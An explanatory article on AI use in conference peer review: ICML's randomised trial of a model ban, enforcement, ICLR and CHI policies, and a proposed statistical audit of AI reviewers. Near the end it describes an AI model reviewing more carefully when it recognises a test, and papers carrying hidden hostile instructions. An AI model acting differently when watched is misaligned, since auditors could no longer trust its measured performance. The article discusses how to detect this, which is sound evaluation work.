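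The researchers first took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. The table gives the results.

| | Moved to the ban | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a report, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

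The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reports under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference.

Some papers under the permissive policy also had reviewers working under the ban, which blurs the comparison, so the researchers ran a second one. They randomly assigned 1,920 flexible reviewers to one policy or the other and looked at 940 papers that had reports from both groups. The two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.07. This time, area chairs saw no difference in quality.

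Using a model could still affect scores. The trial compared two rules, and a rule can change scores only through the reviewers who behave differently because of it. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a model, a gap of 69 percentage points. If those figures are right, the trial rules out an average effect on scores of more than about 0.1 points for reviewers whose behaviour changed. But Pangram's software classed 48% of the randomised reviewers' reports as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, a gap of only 13 percentage points. If the ban changed the behaviour of so few people, the trial could have missed an effect of half a point.

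The survey counts any use and relies on honest answers, while the detector analyzes only the finished text and can mistake polished human writing for a model's. An average can also hide changes that cancel out, such as when using a model leads one reviewer to raise a score and another to lower it.

### What reviewers admitted

The anonymous survey ran in July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions, and 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered. Besides the 22.5% who had broken the ban, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. About 24% of that group had asked a model for feedback, questions or edge cases to raise, 16% had one draft an outline or part of the report, and 15% had one identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

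These figures may be too low, because the survey left out everyone ICML had caught breaking the ban, and winners of its top reviewing award were more likely to respond than others. Adjusting for the award winners barely changed the results.

Reviewers who admitted to doubtful uses often blamed the number of papers they had to review, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. For instance, the permissive policy did not mention checking a paper's technical correctness, and 41% of reviewers under it had used a model for that. A reviewer who asks a model whether a theorem is right may get back a list of gaps, which amounts to a critique the reviewer didn't request.

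About 83% of the reviewers who used a model said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reports, and a similar share said they had checked the model's output very or extremely carefully. One admitted to not feeling like the full owner of the report, and another may have let the model influence the final judgement. Careful checking is easy to claim in a survey, and nobody tested whether these reviewers could defend what they had submitted.

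### How ICML enforced the ban

ICML used hidden text in the papers to look for violations, and deleted the 795 reports it found had broken the ban. It also removed 51 of the 506 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reports broke the ban.

The heaviest penalty fell on reciprocal reviewers, who are authors required to review in return for submitting papers. ICML caught 398 of them breaking the ban and rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 reviewers caught were not reciprocal reviewers for a paper still under consideration, so ICML rejected no papers over their violations.

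ICML said that it imposed this sanction for a broken promise and was not judging the quality of the reports or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer could therefore have a paper rejected for a thoughtful report written with a model's help, but faced no penalty for a careless one written by hand. The sanction also hurt co-authors who had done nothing wrong, and some area chairs had to find new reviewers.

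ICML probably missed most of the reviewers who broke its ban on using models. About 63% of its 17,886 reviewers worked under the ban. If 22.5% of those who were not caught also used a model, roughly 2,900 people broke the rule and ICML identified about one in six. The check was meant to catch only some kinds of use, and ICML accepted missing the others to avoid false accusations. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one report at 1 in 10,000.

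### Answering for a model's words at ICLR

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use models but required them to disclose any use and held them responsible for the output. If a model invented a reference, ICLR would treat the mistake as the reviewer's own. It applied the same principle to papers, requiring a human author "for accountability" even if a model had done all the research.

In November 2025, after complaints about poor AI-written reports, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It ran two AI detectors on more than 75,000 reports and told area chairs which reports both detectors had classed as entirely AI-written. The chairs considered this when judging a report's quality. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers with sound judgements for using a model to help with the writing.

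ICML therefore punished the use of a model regardless of the report's quality, while ICLR set out to punish bad reports whether a person or a model had written them. ICLR's approach is closer to what authors need, since false claims harm them whatever software the reviewer used. It is also harder to apply, because an ICLR area chair had to establish that a report was wrong, whereas ICML could prove a violation without reading the paper. ICLR wrote in its retrospective that reviewers repeatedly flagged for low quality would leave the pool, but it did not report how many reviewers lost papers.

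### Signing a machine's report

When a reviewer submits a model's report under their own name, the conference can identify and sanction them, but they can't fulfill their duty to explain the report. Suppose the report claims that the proof of a lemma is circular, and the authors ask where. A reviewer who worked through the proof can point to the line, but one who copied the claim has to ask the model and relay its answer, so the authors are effectively arguing with the model.

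*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that accountability in peer review depends on whether the reviewer understands and can defend the judgements in the review. Detecting that a model was used reveals little about this, since the reviewer may have used it only to correct the English, or may have checked each point of its critique and come to agree. The paper suggests that conferences separate help with reading and language from help with criticism, scores and recommendations, and require a person to take explicit responsibility for the second group.

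ICML gave area chairs no specific rules on language models, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used one for their work. Of the 72 who described how, 46% used it to combine the reviewers' views and 17% used it to help them understand papers. A reviewer could therefore sign a report written by one model, and an area chair could sign a recommendation based on another model's summary of that report. Neither of the two people on record as responsible would have judged the paper.

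ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, introduced for 2027, is meant to separate the reviewer's contribution from the model's. Reviewers who use a model for any part of a report must also submit their own original assessment, written without AI, and their exchanges with the model. Authors don't see this material, but senior chairs can compare it with the final report, and ICLR treats a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. This gives chairs some evidence of what the reviewer thought before the model was involved. The requirement also adds work for reviewers who may have used a model because they already had too much to do.

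The *Alignment journal* plans not to impose such restrictions, because its founders consider a ban on AI use infeasible and would rather rely on reviewers' reputations and track records. That may work for a small journal whose editors know their reviewers, but ICML's chairs cannot know all 17,886 of theirs.

Nobody pretends to have written a report that is labelled as AI-generated. More than half of the respondents to the ICML survey supported some kind of trial of such reports, and 30% opposed any. But if a false objection in one of them leads to a paper's rejection, only the area chair who believed it can be held accountable. NeurIPS already requires a full justification from chairs who overrule unanimous reviewers. A conference could require the same from a chair who rejects a paper over an objection that only the AI reviewer raised.

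## Designing an audit of AI reviewers

A conference can test an AI reviewer and stop using it if it fails. Suppose a conference receives 250 papers, and three AI reviewers each score every paper from 1 to 6. The 83 papers with the highest average scores go to human experts, who choose which to accept. The conference rejects the other 167 without a human reading them. Agents4Science worked roughly this way, but it used a fixed cut-off score instead of taking the top third.

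An auditor could set this conference five tests.

| Test | Sample | Measure | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | All 250 papers, reviewed a second time | Papers in the top 83 both times | There are fewer than 62 |
| Paired versions | 126 papers, each in a confident and a cautious version | Average difference in the combined score | It is 0.175 points or more |
| Planted errors | 100 papers with one error each | Errors that at least one report identifies | There are fewer than 60 |
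| Reading AI reports | 300 of the 750 reports | Reports with a serious fault | There are any, after one retest |
| Reading rejected papers | 60 of the 167 rejected papers | Papers that experts would accept | There are more than 6 |

A serious fault here means invented content, or a false claim bad enough to justify rejecting the paper. The thresholds are judgement calls, and another conference might tolerate more or less. The auditor should publish them before running the audit. Otherwise, an auditor who saw the system find 52 of the 100 errors could then set the threshold at 50.

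When they submit, authors would have to agree to let the auditor alter copies of their papers. The altered copies would never count towards a decision.

### How large the samples need to be

The repeated-run test has to cover every paper, because whether one paper makes the top 83 depends on the scores of all the others. Two lists of 83 chosen at random would share about 28 papers. If the average scores from the two runs correlate at 0.9 and follow a bell curve, the lists will share about 67, so a threshold of 62 allows for somewhat noisier scores. If the system fails the test, the conference can average several runs or send every paper near the cut-off to a person.

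The auditor first has to decide how small a difference in score between the paired versions is worth detecting. If the papers' average scores have a standard deviation of 1, about 21 of the 83 successful papers are less than 0.25 points above the cut-off, and each would fall below it if more cautious writing lowered its score by 0.25 points. So 0.25 points is a reasonable target.

Suppose the differences between the two versions also have a standard deviation of 1. The average of *n* differences then has a standard error of 1/√*n*. To count as significant at the 5% level, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly that large, luck would push the result below the line half of the time. To detect the shift 80% of the time, the auditor needs it to be another 0.84 standard errors out, which gives

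*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1 / 0.25)² ≈ 126

With 126 papers, the threshold in the table is 1.96/√126, or 0.175 points. Detecting a shift half as large would take 502 papers, twice as many as the conference received.

Running each version several times can reduce the number of papers needed, but only up to a point. Averaging the runs reduces the variation in scores from run to run, but the differences would still vary because rewording affects some papers more than others. Testing more features increases the number of papers needed. An auditor who also tested authors' affiliations and positive results would have three chances of a false alarm, and would need 168 papers to keep the overall risk of one at 5%.

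With 100 papers, the planted-error test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the system finds 64 errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 73%. The threshold of 60 allows for this. A system with a true rate of 50% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 64% would pass about 83% of the time. If the auditor splits the errors into four kinds of 25 each, the margin for each kind grows to about 19 points, which is too wide to show much beyond a complete failure.

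Each error should go in a different paper. A model that misreads one table in a paper may misread the next one too, so five errors in one paper give less information than five in separate papers. If success on errors in the same paper correlates at 0.2, 100 errors spread evenly across 20 papers give as much information as about 56 independent errors, by the same formula that gives the effective number of reviewers.

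When testing AI reports, it is useful to calculate how often a sample from a bad system would contain no serious faults. If 1% of reports had a serious fault, a random sample of 300 would contain none only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So if readers find no serious fault in 300 reports, the true rate is probably below 1%. For any sample with no serious faults, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of reports sampled, whatever the size of the conference.

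A good system can fail the audit by chance. If one in 1,000 of its reports has a serious fault, a sample of 300 will contain at least one faulty report about 26% of the time. The auditor can therefore allow one retest. If exactly one of the first 300 reports has a serious fault, people read 300 more, and the system fails if they find another. A system with serious faults in 1% of its reports would still pass only about 6% of the time.

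However, the 300 reports come from three AI reviewers, with 100 from each. If all 100 of a reviewer's reports are clean, its fault rate could still be as high as 3%. At a conference as large as AAAI-26, even a 1% fault rate would mean about 230 bad reports.

Reading reports probably takes the most time of the five tests, because the reader also has to understand the paper. The scientists who judged AI and human criticisms of *Nature*-family papers spent about nine and a half minutes on each criticism. At that pace, 300 reports with ten criticisms each would take about 475 hours. Checking only the two most damaging criticisms in each report would take about 95 hours.

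### The papers that nobody reads

The last test in the table matters most when AI scores alone can reject a paper. Suppose the experts accept 40 of the 83 papers they receive. The AI reviewers might have found 40 of the 45 acceptable papers in the pile, or 40 of 90. Auditors can't determine which from the 83 papers, because any acceptable papers the AI reviewers missed are among the other 167.

To find out, the auditor draws 60 of the 167 at random and mixes them in with the 83, so that the experts don't know which papers the AI rejected. Suppose the experts would accept nine of the 60, or 15%. The auditor would then estimate that the AI wrongly rejected 25 papers, with a plausible range of about 13 to 37. Adding the 40 acceptable papers it let through gives a total of about 65, of which the AI found 62%, so the system fails.

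The experts' verdicts are noisy too, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, so some of those nine papers may have been lucky. That is another reason to mix the piles. If the experts accept 48% of the AI's choices and 15% of its rejects, luck affects both figures in the same way, and the gap shows that the AI selects better than chance. If they accepted 48% of both, the AI would have done no better than picking the 83 papers at random.

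No expert read 174 of the papers submitted to Agents4Science, and nobody measured how many of them were wrongly rejected. Bianchi and colleagues put all the submitted papers and reviews online, so an outside group could still do this by recruiting experts to read a sample of the rejected papers.

However, adding 60 papers to the experts' 83 means that people read 57% of the submissions instead of a third, which cancels much of the reduction in human reviewing that justified the AI reviewers. A conference might accept that in the first year, then have people read fewer rejected papers once it knows roughly how many good papers it is losing.

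### What is easier than auditing people

The first three tests would be nearly impossible with human reviewers, because they remember what they have read. With AI reviewers, the tests require about 1,800 extra reports, which would cost under $2,000 at AAAI-26's rate of less than a dollar per report.

An auditor can also examine how an AI reviewer reached its verdict if the system works in stages and the output of each stage was saved. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a summary, a critique and suggestions before deciding whether to accept a paper. They then changed one stage at a time, for instance by deleting the critique or adding a sentence to it in favour of rejection, and had the model decide again. If the decision stays the same whatever the critique contains, the model didn't base its decision on the critique.

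Yuan and colleagues found that each stage usually fitted the one before, but that the earlier stages did not consistently support the final decision. Their main analysis used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, so stronger models may do better. A conference that publishes AI reports as the reasons for its decisions should still check that the decisions are actually based on those reports.

The conference has to save these records itself. Under its agreement with AAAI-26, OpenAI kept no copy of the papers or the model's output. That protected unpublished work, but it also meant an auditor could not have gone to OpenAI later for anything the conference had lost.

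### What is harder

An audit result can become outdated quickly. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models label reviews by how analytical their reasoning looked. The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels with those from a second run, another company's model and a newer version of Claude.

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with | Same label | Kappa |
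|---|---|---|
| Itself, run again | 84% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0.14 |

The older Claude model agreed far more with a competitor's model than with its successor. These models were rating reviews rather than papers, but the two versions of Claude Opus also disagreed sharply about ICLR 2027 submissions, which suggests that agreement between versions is no more reliable when models review papers. Chen and colleagues also traced an earlier kappa of 0.09 to a change in the prompt.

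A pass therefore applies only to one model version with one prompt and one set of tools. AAAI promised in its *Overview of the AI Review System* not to update the system partway through the 2026 conference, which meant that every paper had the same reviewer. Between conferences, the organisers can rerun the three automated tests after every change, paying only for the reports. The human reading is too expensive to repeat in full each time, but skipping it would be a mistake, because a new version could pass the automated tests and still make a new kind of error that they don't cover.

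A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. An abstract that contradicts the paper's own table, or two papers that differ only in tone, could reveal the audit. If the model then reviewed those papers more carefully, the audit would overstate how well it normally reviews. Researchers who plant errors for human reviewers usually keep the test secret for the same reason. An auditor can hide the test by sending test papers through the normal submission system among real ones and keeping the two versions of a paper apart.

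An auditor can check whether a model reviews differently when it recognises a test by sending it each of several unaltered papers twice, once among the live submissions and once in a batch that is obviously a test. If the reports from the obvious test are longer, harsher or more accurate, the model is probably responding to the setting, and the auditor should distrust results from any test the model could have recognised.

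The last difficulty is that a model can repeat one fault across the whole conference. A random sample will quickly find a common fault, but it can miss one that affects only a small field. A field with 0.5% of the papers at AAAI-26 would have had about 115, and a random sample of 300 reports would have had a 22% chance of missing all of them. An auditor should therefore draw some reports from every field, even if that means oversampling the small ones.

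### The checks at AAAI-26

According to its overview, AAAI tested its system before using it by running it on papers made to contain mathematical or logical errors, running it repeatedly on the same input to check for consistency, and trying papers that contained hostile instructions. These tests belong in an audit, but the overview gives no pass marks for them, so outsiders could not tell what result would have stopped the pilot.

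During the conference, the team ran the first 30% of papers, about 6,900, through the main review stages and inspected the output by hand before continuing. This is a sensible way to guard against a fault that affects every paper, because people can stop the system before most of the reports are written. It works best if the team decides beforehand how many outputs to read and how many faults would halt the run.

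Once the reports were finished, another OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked each one for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities. Biswas and colleagues did not tell it that an AI had written the reports. They also did not give it the papers, so it could not detect errors such as a false claim about a proof.

People then read every report that o4-mini had flagged. They found several papers that broke the anonymity rules and a few that raised ethical concerns, such as possible violations of software licences. These are problems with the papers, not the reports. Because people read only flagged reports at this stage, the check could not show how many faulty reports o4-mini had passed. The check has the same gap as Agents4Science, and reading a random sample of unflagged reports would fill it.

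AAAI relied on senior committee members to catch bias by looking for biased statements in the reports. That would catch an insulting remark about an author's country. But a report can be polite and reasonable yet half a point harsher than it would have been under another name, and only a paired-version test can detect that.

### What CHI 2027 promises

CHI, the human-computer interaction conference, is using AI more cautiously. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, promise that no AI system will accept or reject a paper. They also admit that putting a human in the loop protects authors only if everyone knows who sees the tool's output, what those people should do with it and what happens when they disagree with it.

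For each tool, they set out to explain what problem it addresses, what it does and does not do, where human judgement comes in, how they tested it and what its known limits are. Other conferences could copy this list as it stands.

The tool that most needs an audit is a report that scores each paper on originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* describes how the report would help associate chairs (CHI's area chairs) reject weak papers before full review. If the report flags a paper as a candidate for early rejection, the associate chair reads the paper alongside the report and decides independently. Two more senior people must confirm a rejection, and the associate chair gives the authors written feedback.

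It isn't clear whether CHI still uses this report. In late August 2026, Florian Echtler asked the organisers to publish its rubric or prompt and to name the model (Echtler, 2026). Two days later, Cox and colleagues listed the report as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review". That could mean that CHI dropped it, or only that it plays no part in the full review that follows. The process page still describes it.

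As described, this is much safer than the procedure at Agents4Science, because a person reads every paper before rejecting it. The weakness is that the associate chair, who handles about 15 papers, can see the AI's opinion while reading each candidate. As at AAAI, the organisers could measure the opinion's influence by withholding the AI's report for a random half of the candidates.

Cox and colleagues argue for comparing the tools with the existing human process, which also makes mistakes, not a perfect one. This is fair, but it requires figures for both. An AI reviewer that finds 55 of 100 planted errors would fail the audit above but may still be better than the people it would replace. The auditor should therefore have some human reviewers read the same altered papers.

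### Who should run the audit

So far, the builders of AI review systems have mostly done the evaluations themselves. Biswas and colleagues built and evaluated a system at AAAI-26, as did Bianchi and colleagues at Agents4Science. Both teams published unflattering results, so there is no reason to suspect them of hiding anything. But builders tend to test for the faults they thought of, which they have already tried to fix.

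The 2026 paper *Position* proposes that people and AI have separate roles in peer review and supervise each other. The builders and auditors of an AI reviewer also need to be separate. A good auditor would have no role in the system, no paper under review at the conference and no money from the company that supplies the model. The last condition matters because OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI-26. Two conferences could audit each other's systems at little cost, but each would have to avoid being lenient in the hope of a lenient audit in return.

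The auditor needs to run the real system, with the same prompt, settings and tools, on papers they choose. They also need the stored output from every stage, all the scores, and the rejected papers with the reports on them. An auditor who gets only a selection of finished reports from the organisers can't check any of the five results in the table.

AAAI did not publish its exact prompts because authors could use them to tailor their papers or write better hidden instructions. Echtler wanted CHI to publish its prompt. Both positions are reasonable, and a conference can mostly satisfy them by showing the prompt to the auditor in confidence and publishing it when the system is retired. Secrecy gives only partial protection anyway, since some rewrites that raise a paper's scores under one prompt also raise them under another.

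There is less reason to keep the model's name secret. Knowing it gives authors little advantage over trying their paper on the three or four leading models. Without the name, nobody can tell whether last year's audit still applies.

### What to publish

The conference should publish the audit plan before the test and every result afterward, including the failures, with the model version and the dates. If it reports only the tests that the system passed, readers can't tell how many tests it ran. AAAI promised a technical report on its pilot and published one, and Cox and colleagues say they will report on CHI's tools after the 2027 conference.

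An audit should report results by field where there are enough papers to do so. CHI 2026 published its early rejections this way, and desk rejections ranged from 6 of 436 papers (1.4%) in one group for qualitative research to 60 of 335 (17.9%) in computational interaction. An auditor can use such a gap to decide where to look first, though it doesn't prove unfairness, because some fields may attract more incomplete or off-topic papers. If an AI tool had produced this gap, the auditor would want to read many of the 60 rejected papers.

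### How authors can appeal

Authors at AAAI-26 could reply to the AI report. The system did not revise the report in response, but the human reviewers could take the reply into account. Authors could also report serious problems in a private comment visible only to senior committee members and those above them. However, authors rejected in the first phase, whom a bad AI report might have hurt most, could not reply before the decision.

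SIGCHI, the professional body behind CHI, has a general procedure for authors who consider a review unfair. They appeal first to the associate chair handling the paper, then to increasingly senior chairs, and finally to the Association for Computing Machinery, the parent organisation. This suits a dispute with a human reviewer, but the first step is awkward when the error is an AI's, because the associate chair may have believed the AI's report.

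It would be better for an appeal to go first to someone who has not relied on the AI report. The author would identify the false statement in the report and the passage of the paper that contradicts it, and this person would check only that. If the author is right and the error could have affected the decision, people who have not seen the AI report would review the paper again. In the invented conference, if a tenth of the 167 rejected authors appealed, there would be about 17 short checks, which is manageable. The conference has to leave time for them before it announces the final programme.

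An appeal against a human reviewer concerns one report, but when an appeal exposes an AI reviewer's mistake, the same mistake may be in dozens of other reports where the papers' authors did not notice it or did not think it worth complaining about. The organisers should search the stored reports for the mistake and reopen every decision it could have changed, whether or not the authors appealed.
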